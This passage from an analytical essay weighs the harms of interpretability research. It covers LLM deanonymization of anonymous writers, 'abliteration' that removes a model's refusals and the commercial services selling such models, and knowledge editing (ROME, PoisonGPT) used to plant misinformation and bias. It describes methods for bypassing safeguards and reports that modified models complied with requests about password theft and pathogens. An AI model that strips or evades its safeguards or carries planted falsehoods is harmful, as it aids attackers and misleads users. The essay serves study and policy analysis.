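On Reddit comments, the countable features alone ranked a same-author pair above a different-author pair 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With the correction, this rose to 80%, close to the 84% of a purely neural system. On Amazon reviews, the figures were 71% for the countable features alone, 90% with the correction and 91% for the neural system.

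Because much of the accuracy comes from the correction, Zeng and colleagues also report how much of each verdict rests on the countable features. For a verdict of "same author" the share is

$$\frac{1+s}{1+s+|r|}$$

One example from Zeng and colleagues shows a problem with this formula. For two passages of fan fiction by the same person, *s* was 0.20, below the 0.5 threshold for "same author", so the grammatical features alone pointed to different authors. The network added 0.82, which raised the score to 1.02 and changed the result to "same author". The formula still gives a share of 0.59, which they call moderately high.

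The system can then list the habits that the passages share: both use the passive voice a lot, and neither contains a comma. These observations are true and easy to check, but they were not enough for the system itself to attribute both passages to the same author.

The way the method selects features makes this worse. After concluding "same author", it selects unusual habits that both texts share, and after concluding "different authors", it selects the biggest differences. With over 600 features to choose from, it will nearly always find five that support its conclusion. A jury that saw only the list might find it convincing even when the conclusion was wrong.

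The method can also help the defence. It reports *s* and *r* separately, so a lawyer could show that the countable evidence pointed the other way. An ordinary neural network, or a language model that writes its own justification, gives a lawyer nothing comparable to examine. Explanations can help in simpler cases too. If the main reason for a match is "mathematical equations", an analyst can see that the software has probably matched the subject rather than the author. Much depends on whether the analyst looks for the features that don't match.

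### Identifying people without analysing style

Explanations may matter less to anonymous writers than what language models can do without them. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) used no interpretability tool and relied mainly on what people say, such as where they studied or which films they like. The language models summarised people's posts, searched for similar profiles, compared the likeliest matches and rated their own confidence.

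The researchers needed cases where they knew the right answer. For one test, they used accounts on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose owners had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers. For two other tests, they split each Reddit user's posts in two and tried to match the halves. They compared the results with versions of the attack that had matched Netflix ratings to public film reviews.

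Precision is the share of the attack's matches that are correct, and recall is the share of people it finds. The table gives recall when the attack is set to reach 99% precision.

| What the attack had to match | Candidates | Recall with language models | Recall with the older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profiles and Hacker News accounts | about 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| One person's posts in different Reddit film forums | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |
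| One person's Reddit comments, at least a year apart | 10,000 | about a third | close to 0% |

In the Hacker News test, recall at 90% precision was 68.3% with 1,000 candidates and 55.2% with 89,000, so adding candidates gave writers surprisingly little protection. Saying less protected people much more in the film forums, where, at the same precision, the attack identified 3.1% of those who had mentioned just one film in both halves of their posts and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

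Lermen and colleagues also gave a language model agent web access and asked it to identify 338 Hacker News users from edited profiles. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, at $1 to $4 per profile. The agent then tried to identify 33 scientists from interviews that Anthropic had published with their names removed, and it named 11. The researchers think nine of the 11 were right, but they had to check by hand and could not be certain.

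People who link to their LinkedIn profiles are hardly the most careful about anonymity, so recall would probably be lower for a whistleblower. Precision depends on something an investigator often doesn't know, which is how likely it is that the writer is among the candidates at all. If that probability is π, then

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + \pi\,\text{FMR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPIR}}$$

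TPR is the recall. FMR is how often the attack picks the wrong candidate when the right one is available, and FPIR is how often it picks someone when the right one is missing. Suppose the recall is 50% and both error rates are 1%. If every writer is among the candidates, 98% of the matches are correct. If only one writer in a hundred is among them, two out of three matches point to the wrong person. The same arithmetic applies to matches based on style, even when they come with a list of shared habits.

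Lermen and colleagues estimate that if only one writer in 10,000 had a match, their attack could still identify 9% of those writers at 90% precision. This is hard to believe on their evidence, because it would require no more than about one false match per million people without a match, and they tested only 5,000 such people.

Newer models may need much less text. *Frontier models need only one text* (November 2026) reports that leading models can identify an author, human or AI, from a single text. Accuracy was higher for writers the model was familiar with, so people with little writing online may be safer.

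Explainable attribution adds little harm for people who post a lot about themselves. A stalker with a few dollars can already do more to identify them with an ordinary chatbot subscription than with a map of writing styles. Style matters more when the text contains no details about its author, as with a short memo or an unsigned news article.

### An agent that identifies authors and helps them hide

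In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) measured how much named style features help an LLM agent identify who wrote news articles. The agent calculates simple features, such as average sentence length, the number of different words and the amount of punctuation, and gives them to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with a summary of the writing style. The model then judges whether two articles share an author.

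In the easier test, the agent had up to 500 earlier articles by one journalist and had to pick out that journalist's work from a set in which half the articles were by other people. The researchers scored it with F1, which combines precision and recall, where 1 is a perfect score. GPT-4.1 scored 0.681 when it compared the writing without the calculated features and 0.827 with them. When it had to tell three target journalists apart, it scored 0.198 without the features and 0.595 with them.

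This comes close to measuring the added harm directly, since the attacker has the same model and the same articles in both conditions. The features helped a lot, but GPT-4.1 is an old model. If newer models can name an author from a single text, they may already detect most of the information that the features provided to GPT-4.1.

In the harder test, the agent received an article but no list of suspects. Using a database of journalists and their work, it ranked the true author first 7.8% of the time and in its top three 15.6% of the time. Without the calculated features, those rates were 4.2% and 9.2%. When it had to search the web for candidates instead, it got none right. An employer with an archive of staff emails is therefore much better placed to use this method than a stranger.

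The agent also records which features identified the author, and Zhang and Zhang used this record to write instructions for disguising the article. If long sentences and technical vocabulary identified the author, the instructions would be to shorten the sentences and use plainer words. A language model then rewrote the article.

| Version of the article | One known journalist (F1) | No suspects (author in top three) |
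|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.827 | 15.6% |
| Ordinary paraphrase | 0.762 | 3.5% |
| Rewrite guided by the agent's reasons | 0.561 | 1.2% |

Here the explanation clearly helps the writer. If a writer only asks a chatbot to paraphrase their article, an opponent who already suspects them can still recognise them fairly easily, because a paraphrase often keeps the original sentence structure. Knowing which habits to change brought the agent's accuracy close to chance.

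Zhang and Zhang tested the rewritten articles only against the agent whose reasons had guided the rewriting. A different system might rely on writing habits that this agent did not detect, so HIATUS's contest between rival teams is a better test in principle. Zhang and Zhang also used an automatic comparison, rather than human readers, to check whether the meaning had survived. A whistleblower who uses a commercial chatbot to disguise a document has to send the undisguised version to the chatbot's provider first.

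### What the researchers released

The ethics statements in this field are mostly short. Alshomary and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 paper that attribution can reveal who wrote something online, but argue that explaining the software's decisions lets users see whether its predictions are "baseless". The readers in their own study did not manage this when the software was wrong, which weakens this defence. Zeng and colleagues note that their data was public and anonymised, and that interpretability makes errors and biases easier to detect. They do not mention anonymous writers. Man and colleagues discuss the limits of their method's accuracy and explanations, but not how it could affect someone's privacy.

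All three lines of work led to public tools or code. IXAM is open-source and lets users upload their own texts and choose their own attribution model. Zhang and Zhang hope to raise awareness of the risk and encourage defences.

Lermen and colleagues were more careful. They withheld their code, their processed data and the exact prompts for the web-searching agent, and an ethics board at ETH Zurich approved the study. They published the findings because they believed that any moderately capable attacker could already do the same with public models, and that users who don't know this can't protect themselves.

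Neither they nor Zhang and Zhang expect model refusals to offer much protection. GPT-4.1 usually refused only blunt requests to identify an anonymous author, and the individual steps of an attack look like ordinary summarising, searching and comparing. Limits on bulk downloads of users' posts might protect writers better, because an attacker needs other writing to compare with the anonymous text.

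Changing a text's style also leaves its content in place. Suppose a nurse reports falsified records on her ward. She can shorten her sentences and drop her favourite phrases, but she still has to say what happened, and her employer knows who was on duty that night. She could leave out the date, but that would make the report somewhat less useful. Lermen and colleagues point to earlier research in which language models removed such details from texts, and warn that even these methods leave clues.

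## The refusal direction, from research paper to commercial service

Lermen and colleagues withheld the code that helped them unmask anonymous writers. Two years earlier, another group had found a way to switch off a chat model's refusals and published it in full, with a demonstration anyone could run. Other people have since used the method to make thousands of modified models, and at least one company sells access to such models.

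In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied what happens inside a model when it refuses a request. Initial training produces a base model, which only continues the text it receives. The developer then fine-tunes it, training it further on a smaller set of examples, so that it follows instructions but refuses harmful ones. In a preview of the paper, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the researchers explain that they first looked for the individual parts of the network that together produce a refusal. This gave them only a rough outline, so they looked for a direction instead.

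"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" identifies a refusal direction in each of 13 open-weight chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Suppressing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One model declined to list five books about machine learning, saying this would be "unethical and potentially harmful". Together, these results show that the direction affects what the model does, which a probe alone could not show.

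Someone who has a model's weights can make the change permanent without retraining the model, and Arditi and colleagues found that doing so hardly affected its other abilities. People had already discovered that adding certain strings of text to the end of a harmful request can make a model comply. Arditi and colleagues found that these strings suppress the refusal direction, which helps explain why they work.

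To measure refusals in the preview, the researchers gave the models 100 harmful instructions, looked for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", and had another model judge whether each answer was safe. Neither check shows whether the advice in an answer would work, so the results measure a model's willingness to help rather than its ability to. The researchers call what they found the refusal direction for convenience, but they caution that it might represent "harm" or "danger", or something people have no word for.

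### More than one direction

Models refuse for many reasons. They decline to help with crimes, but they also tell users that a question lacks a necessary detail or that a chatbot has no childhood to describe. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 categories of refusal in two models, Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. A February 2026 version of the paper reports a distinct direction for each category. The directions for hate speech and for help with crimes nearly coincide, with a cosine similarity of 0.92. The direction for incomplete questions is almost perpendicular to a general safety direction, with a similarity of 0.13.

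Yet adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. As the researchers increased the strength, the model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusals. One direction made the model stress that it wasn't human, and another made it reply with a few confused words. Joad and colleagues suggest that all refusals share a small core of features, and that many other features are specific to particular topics and styles.

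Suppressing a direction worked less consistently. It stopped most refusals in Gemma, but removing Llama's safety direction was less effective. The researchers suspect that Llama has several redundant routes to a refusal and that some of them survived. They tested two fairly small models, which isn't enough to show how common this is. Arditi and colleagues' result still accurately describes how easily someone can control refusal in many models, but it oversimplified how models represent refusal.

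### The case for publishing

In the preview, the researchers asked whether it was "net good" to publish a new way of removing a model's safeguards. They thought it created no new risk, because anyone with the weights could already undo safety training cheaply by fine-tuning the model on harmful examples. The developers of all the models in the study had also released the base versions, which had no safety training. They acknowledged that their method was even simpler and cheaper than fine-tuning. They hoped that further evidence of how fragile safety training is would lead to better methods and help developers decide whether to release the weights of more powerful models.

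Fine-tuning could already remove a model's refusals. In 2023, Simon Lermen and two colleagues used it to undo the safety training of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. In the same year, according to *what does abliteration actually cost*, a developer put a chat model without refusals on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. The developer had made it by fine-tuning on data with the refusals removed.

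A method can add risk even when experts can already do the same thing another way. Fine-tuning takes a suitable dataset, some computing time and enough skill to avoid damaging the model. Arditi and colleagues describe their method in the abstract as "simpler and more efficient than fine-tuning". If that is true, more people will be able to remove a model's refusals, an added harm that the paper's ethics discussion mentions but does not pursue.

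The argument about base models was weaker from the start. A base model has not been trained as an assistant, so someone who wants its help has to prompt it carefully or fine-tune it. Removing refusals from a finished chat model leaves its assistant training in place. This matters more now that people use models as agents, because developers do much of the training for agent work after the base stage.

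### Thousands of copies and a paid service

Hobbyists soon adapted the technique and named it "abliteration", from "ablate" and "obliterate". One of the original research project's supervisors later commented under the preview that about 5,000 models on Hugging Face had "abliterated" in their names, and three of them had more than 100,000 downloads each. The supervisor found this surprising, since the project had begun as an attempt to understand how refusal works.

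Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article in Transformer, that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with one of three labels indicating missing safeguards in July 2026. Comparing this count with the earlier figure does not show how fast the technique spread, because the later count covers more labels and can include models that people made by fine-tuning.

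Neither figure is a count of users. One person can upload the same model several times in different sizes and formats, and a model that nobody downloads counts as much as one with 100,000 downloads. The modified models are also a tiny part of the site. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) describes a November 2026 scan that covered about 3.27 million public model collections, and 6,500 is 0.2% of that total.

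By September 2026, customers could use a modified model without downloading it. Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, reported on a Palo Alto start-up that sells access to a modified version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in August. The start-up advertises the model for offensive cybersecurity work that other models refuse to do. A spokesperson said the model would still refuse to write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm.

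The start-up mainly targets security teams, including those that test AI agents for banks, according to Pixel Magazine's *Startup vende modelos de IA “desguardados” como serviço pronto a usar* (2026). Some of these customers have good reason to want such a model, because they need to learn what an attacker could do with one. But the service also spares customers the enormous download and expensive hardware that a model of this size requires. For a would-be attacker with little money or skill, that may help more than the removal of the refusals, which someone else had already done for free.

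The company says on its website that it changes only refusal, so the model's abilities "carry over unchanged". Its published test results fit that claim, because they match Z.ai's results for the original model. Pixel Magazine reports that the modified model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding security flaws, and completed 105 attack-development tasks in two hours. Baptista and Chen had reported the same score and number of tasks from Z.ai for the original model. The modification may have had no effect on either test, or the start-up may have repeated Z.ai's figures instead of measuring its own.

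There is evidence that removing refusals also changes other behaviour. In a July 2026 comparison, researchers asked original and modified versions of two open-weight models to predict each week, for 18 weeks, whether the shares of 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall. None of the models refused the task, so any difference between the versions was a side effect. The modified versions were more optimistic, by 12 percentage points for a Gemma model and 7 for a model from Alibaba's Qwen family, and used fewer words of doubt when criticising their own answers. They were no better at picking shares. Modification made the Gemma model less confident and the Qwen model more confident, so a user cannot apply one standard correction. A bank that tests its defences with a modified model may therefore learn less than it expects about how the original would behave.

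Wright (2026) reported in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’* that the start-up added a cheaper model in October. Wright also cites a TechCrunch test in which the company's service agreed to write code for stealing saved passwords and to help with growing a dangerous pathogen. The test shows that the service will try to answer, but like Arditi and colleagues' original measurements, it does not show whether the answers were any good.

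### What removing the refusals added to GLM-5.3

About a month after the start-up began selling its first GLM-5.3 product, Anthropic published its own tests of the original model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations because it could build complete cyberattacks by itself. Vonk (2026) gives the figures in *Open weights, no brakes*. GLM-5.3 built a working attack on a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview did so in 56. On a harder test, which required taking full control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview 6%. GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, had scored zero.

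One researcher also left GLM-5.3 to work for a day on a private copy of a popular browser, with less than an hour of supervision. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

These results measure abilities that GLM-5.3 has whether or not anyone removes its refusals. Fasano and colleagues tested its safeguards separately and used simple techniques to get past them between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. Wright reports that one of the techniques was abliteration. According to Stokel-Walker, once the model's restrictions were removed, it complied with every harmful request in one set of tests. Vonk puts the cost of removing them at about $1,200.

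Even the least successful of Anthropic's techniques worked 64% of the time, so removing the refusals can add at most 36 percentage points of harm on this measure. Abliteration's advantage over the best alternative could be much smaller. Someone willing to rephrase a refused request a few times might close most of that gap, although an agent that works unattended for hours would benefit more from never refusing.

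For some cyberattacks, removing a model's refusals may add little because the model already helps with them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation assessed GLM-5.2 in July 2026 and found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop attacks as an agent (CAISI, 2026). Refusals could still matter more on other subjects, such as biological weapons.

Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, so it has a commercial interest in showing that open weights are dangerous. But Fasano and colleagues cite a separate assessment by CAISI that supports Anthropic's view of GLM-5.3's abilities. CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations.

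### Evidence of actual harm

Nobody has publicly traced a serious attack to a model whose refusals were removed with this method. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, pointed out in early October 2026 that no serious attacks had been publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 either, more than a month after its release. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that Lambert saw this as a weakness in the case for banning open models.

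By the end of the month Lambert was less sure. After the PHP disclosures and other serious vulnerabilities, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) described that period as the moment when the cyber risks of AI models "started to materialize". These discoveries are a reason to worry about AI and hacking in general, but they are not evidence that criminals used a modified open-weight model. The Anthropic researchers forecast that both governments and other attackers will do real damage with models like GLM-5.3.

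The lack of known cases is only weak evidence of safety. A company that runs a closed model can search its logs for misuse, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, but nobody keeps logs for a model on a criminal's own computer. An investigator who finds malicious code usually can't tell whether a model wrote it, or which one. Small crimes, such as fraud with better-written emails, would be even harder to trace to a model.

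The best-documented victims so far are people who downloaded models. Faisal reports that the November scan found five malicious collections on Hugging Face, with 2,428 downloads. The largest campaign hid a Windows program that could take over a computer inside two supposedly "uncensored" models. The label made the download attractive, but the program was ordinary malware. It would have worked just as well if the refusal direction had never been found, though perhaps fewer people would have downloaded it.

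The possible harm must be weighed against the benefits, since refusals can get in a defender's way. AI agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that the company turned to an open-weight model for its defence after a commercial one refused to help. Because GLM-5.2 was already fairly permissive, this is a better argument for open weights, or for commercial models that can recognise a legitimate defender, than for removing refusals.

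### How much the paper caused

The paid service is directly linked to the paper, since the start-up uses the same technical name for its process that Arditi and colleagues used for theirs. The thousands of models with "abliterated" in their names come from an adaptation of the same work, and the researchers' public demonstration presumably made the work easier to adapt. It seems fair to credit the paper with most of this method's spread.

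It is harder to estimate how many models without refusals would exist if the paper had never appeared. People already wanted such models in 2023 and could make them by fine-tuning. Without an easier method, some of the people who now use abliteration would have fine-tuned models instead, and others would have downloaded those models. There would probably be fewer of them, and they might work less well, but a company with paying customers could have afforded the fine-tuning.

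Another group might also have found the method soon afterwards. The preview describes earlier work by Zou and colleagues, who had found directions for harmfulness in a chat model and used them to make it refuse more often. Finding directions by comparing contrasting examples was already common. But Rimsky and colleagues had tried to steer a model away from refusal, and this did not work when the model wrote free text rather than answered multiple-choice questions. Arditi and colleagues therefore removed a doubt about whether the idea would work. Publishing probably made the method available some months earlier, perhaps a year or two.

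The paper therefore has a large share of the responsibility for a popular technique, a smaller share for the supply of models without refusals, and an unknown share for a harm that nobody has yet measured. The researchers' claim of no new risk was too strong. A claim that the new risk was small would have been easier to defend in 2024, when the best open-weight models were much less useful to an attacker. Models have improved greatly since then, and the same method for removing refusals becomes more dangerous as the models themselves become more dangerous.

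### How the platform and policy analysts responded

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals isn't necessarily designed for any of these, so the company has to judge each model's purpose. Stokel-Walker reports that in early October 2026 it removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. Another modified GLM-5.3 by the same uploader stayed on the site, but users have to accept certain conditions on a form to access it. The uploader claims this second model refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. The company did not answer questions about why it removed one model and not others.

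If the name was the deciding factor, uploaders can easily get around the policy by describing the same file as a research model. But a ban on every model without refusals would also affect security researchers and people who study how refusal works, and it would not remove the copies that people already have. It would mainly make such models harder to find. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, thinks that would have some value. He told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that this is very different from offering the finished models to everyone.

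George Kurtz, the chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, called the modified models "certainly problematic". The developer of one removal tool disagreed, saying the process merely turns a model into "an answering machine". According to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the Transformer article, the same developer attributes most of the demand to legitimate research. Woodward also accepts that the models help security professionals investigate vulnerabilities. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, does not think such benefits outweigh the risks, because nobody can control a model after its release.

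None of them gives figures for how many users are researchers and how many are criminals. The developer of a removal tool has an obvious reason to think well of its users, just as the head of a security company does to warn about attackers.

Arditi told Transformer, "I honestly feel a bit torn." He would like a middle way between models that their developers control completely and models with almost no restrictions left. According to 何, Arditi suggests studying how users could customise a model without removing all of its safeguards. A hospital's model, for example, might discuss lethal doses but still refuse to help with a cyberattack. On an open-weight model, this would work only for users who want to keep the remaining safeguards, since anyone else could remove them.

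Wright found few rules that would apply to the start-up in the United States. The Trump administration had introduced a voluntary scheme in August 2026 for checking new models before release, but it exempts open-source models, and no federal rule requires developers to build in particular safeguards. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, called it "alarming" that US companies were selling access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation. A rule about paid services would be easier to enforce than one about downloads, because a company has an address, a bank account and a list of customers, and it could check customers' identities before giving them access.

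### What defenders gained

The refusal direction also gave defenders a specific weakness to fix. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse in a stock phrase, which seems to concentrate the refusal in one place where it is easy to remove. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025), Abu Shairah and colleagues trained models on longer refusals that first discuss the request and explain what is wrong with it, which spreads the refusal over many more words. When the researchers applied abliteration to these models, refusal rates fell by at most 10%, compared with 70–80% for the same models without the extra training.

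In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (2024), Yu and colleagues, most of them at Meta, suppressed the refusal direction at random during training, so that the model had to learn to refuse without relying on it. Three models became considerably harder to trick with adversarial prompts, and the training took less computation than earlier methods of the same kind. This is perhaps the clearest benefit of publication, because the method also protects closed models, which users can attack only through prompts.

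Both defences make one method of removal less effective, but anyone who has the weights of an open-weight model can try another, including the fine-tuning that Arditi and colleagues cited as the reason their paper was harmless. Abu Shairah and colleagues tested only small models, with at most 7 billion parameters. An attacker who spends $1,200 on a large model can afford to try several methods.

A developer can avoid this problem by preventing the model from learning the dangerous material. Refusals then matter less, because even a model that always answers can't explain what it doesn't know. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering text relevant to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. To simulate an attack, they then trained the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of such text. The models resisted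 this far better than models that had received protective training after pretraining, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt or gave them a search tool that found it, so filtering would hinder an attacker with the right documents less than one who relied on the model's memory. Filtering also has to happen before the main training, so it does nothing for models that are already public. The UK AI Security Institute notes in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that developers can no longer monitor or withdraw those models.

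Filtering training data probably works better for biology than for hacking. A developer can leave out papers on how to make a virus more dangerous, and most users will never notice. But programmers want models that can find and repair software flaws, and a model that does this well has learned much of what it needs to exploit them.

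## Changing facts and character traits inside a model

Abliteration changes how a model responds to a whole class of requests. Knowledge editing is much narrower. It rewrites one fact in a model's weights and leaves the rest nearly unchanged. A company might use it to update a model when Germany gets a new chancellor, without paying for retraining, but a propagandist might use it to make a model say that vaccines contain microchips.

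### Finding a fact and rewriting it

Knowledge editing grew out of attempts to find where a model recalls what it knows. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, gave the model GPT-2 XL sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". They then scrambled the numbers that represent "Space Needle", so that the model would probably get the answer wrong, and put back the original activations at one location at a time. The contribution of each location was

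$$\text{effect} = P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{scrambled, one location restored}) - P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{scrambled})$$

Across 1,000 facts, scrambling lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single location in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points.

Further tests pointed to the feed-forward modules of the middle layers, which process the activations for each token separately. Meng and colleagues treated part of such a module as a lookup table. A matrix *W* turns a key *k*, which represents the subject, into a value *v*, which represents what the model knows about it. Their editing method, ROME, replaces *W* with a matrix *Ŵ* that gives one subject's key *k*\* a new value *v*\* and disturbs the other entries as little as possible:

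$$\text{minimise } \|\hat{W}K - V\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

*K* and *V* hold the other keys and values. Suppose the key for the Space Needle is (1, 0) and the key for the Colosseum is (0, 1). The first column of the matrix then holds the Space Needle's value and the second holds the Colosseum's, so an editor can change the Space Needle's location to Paris without changing the Colosseum's. In a real model the keys overlap, so the method can only keep the effect on other facts small.

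Meng and colleagues compared ROME with fine-tuning by inserting 2,000 false statements into GPT-J, one at a time. The first two columns of results show how often the model assigned a higher probability to the false answer than to the true one. The last column shows how often the true answer still had the higher probability for similar subjects that the edit should not have affected.

| Method | False answer preferred | Same, with the question reworded | Similar subjects still right |
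|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16% | 19% | 83% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 100% | 97% | 10% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 100% | 48% | 79% |
| ROME | 100% | 99% | 79% |

Fine-tuning could already plant a false fact, but it either damaged what the model knew about similar subjects or failed when the question was reworded. In another example, the researchers edited GPT-2 XL so that it placed the physicist Pierre Curie in medicine. Two rival editing methods also caused the model to place the physicist Robert Millikan in medicine, but ROME did not.

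ROME edits one fact at a time, and only in one direction, so a model that learns a new answer to "What is the landmark in Seattle?" does not learn the reverse. MEMIT, which followed in 2023, can edit many facts at once. According to Barez and colleagues, both methods substantially damaged models' general abilities, while newer ones such as AlphaEdit do much less damage. They point out that the newer methods' precision also makes a malicious edit harder to notice.

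### PoisonGPT

Meng and colleagues warned that people could use editing to add misinformation to a model. *PoisonGPT*, by Huynh and Hardouin, describes a demonstration of this that their company, Mithril Security, staged in 2023. They used ROME to make GPT-J answer that Yuri Gagarin was the first man to land on the moon. They then uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that developed the original. In their scenario, a school downloads the model for a history chatbot and passes the error on to its pupils.

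The edited model's accuracy on the ToxiGen benchmark differed from the original's by only 0.1%. Huynh and Hardouin concluded that benchmarks can hardly detect this kind of tampering. But ToxiGen is about hateful language, so a false claim about the moon landing was unlikely to affect the score. A history quiz would have been a fairer test, although no quiz can cover every fact someone might change.

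Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril Security publicly admitted that the model was malicious, so the episode does not show whether the platform would have found the problem on its own. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the fake page told visitors that it was not the real EleutherAI and was for research only, but not that the model was rigged. Tech Newsday's *Mithril Security employs AI model to spread misinformation* reports that a Hugging Face spokesperson agreed that AI models need closer scrutiny.

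Mithril Security had a commercial reason to publicize the risk. The same post promotes AICert, the company's tool for proving where a model came from, and invites readers to join the waiting list. Huynh and Hardouin also acknowledge that the false name is easy to defend against, because it relies on users mistyping the real one and only EleutherAI's administrators can upload to the real page. They report no download figures and no cases of the model misleading anyone.

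### Planting misinformation and bias

*Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea more systematically on five open-weight models. It compared ROME with fine-tuning a single layer and with putting the false claim in the prompt. Some claims concerned common knowledge, such as what vaccines contain, and others used specialised scientific terms. The table shows how often the models gave the planted answer to a direct question, averaged across all five.

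| Method | Common knowledge | Specialised claims |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 74% | 65% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 60% | 51% |
| False claim in the prompt | 92% | 89% |

The prompt worked best, but it isn't stored in the model's weights, so it is useful to someone who runs a chatbot but not to someone who wants others to download a tampered model. For the second purpose, ROME's advantage over fine-tuning was about 14 percentage points, but it varied across the five models. On Alpaca, fine-tuning planted 78% of the common-knowledge claims and ROME only 45%.

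Editing could also make models prejudiced. The researchers taught models sentences such as "Poor performer in math is female", then described a girl and a boy in a maths class and asked which one was the poor performer. For Llama 3, the share of biased answers to such questions about gender rose from 44% to 92% with both ROME and fine-tuning. Editing in a single biased sentence about gender also made the model more biased on questions about race, religion and sexual orientation.

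Chen and colleagues call these edits stealthy because they changed Llama 3's scores on four tests of general knowledge and reasoning by at most 1.3 points. Edits that corrected errors changed the scores about as little. But their results also suggest that some harmful edits can be detected. They measured the spread of prejudice with BBQ, a standard fairness test, and anyone else who ran BBQ on the model before and after an edit could see it too. A single false claim about vaccines would be harder to find without asking the model about vaccines. Chen and colleagues suspect that people have already misused editing in this way, but they do not cite a case.

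### What locating the facts contributed

Meng and colleagues used their tracing results to choose which layer to edit. If finding a fact makes it easier to change, interpretability gave attackers something important. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether it does, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They traced each fact to the layers where the model seemed to store it, edited it in various layers and measured how well each edit worked.

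Many of the facts seemed to lie outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally change, yet ROME still rewrote them. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Edits at ROME's usual layer worked slightly less well on facts that seemed to be stored there. The researchers tried other editing methods and other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, and tracing never explained more than another 3.2% of the variation.

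Hase and colleagues suggest that a model gathers information about a subject over many layers, so a strong edit in one layer can override the information from the others. An attacker therefore doesn't need to find where a fact is stored before changing it.

Interpretability still helped create ROME. Tracing drew attention to the feed-forward modules and to the last token of the subject's name, and ROME works better at that token than at others. ROME also depends on the idea of a lookup table, which came from research into how models work. The fairest estimate of the added harm is that interpretability made planted facts more precise and somewhat more reliable, when fine-tuning could already plant them crudely. That estimate may need to rise, because Hase and colleagues thought interpretability would probably improve editing at some point, and Barez and colleagues credit the newer, cleaner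 editors to insights into how models represent knowledge.

### Persona vectors

Character traits can also have directions in a model's activations. In 2025, Anthropic researchers introduced persona vectors, steering directions extracted automatically from a plain description of a trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers can use these vectors to bring out, suppress or monitor a trait, for example to correct an unwanted change of character after fine-tuning.

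The traits include flattery, a tendency to invent facts, and one that researchers call "evil". *Steering at the Source* (2026) defines evil as "actively seeking to harm, manipulate, and cause suffering to humans". Like other steering directions, one that suppresses evil can also induce it. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) followed the directions for evil and flattery through a model's initial training and found that they changed most in its early stages, so they are not a by-product of the final training that turns a model into a chatbot.

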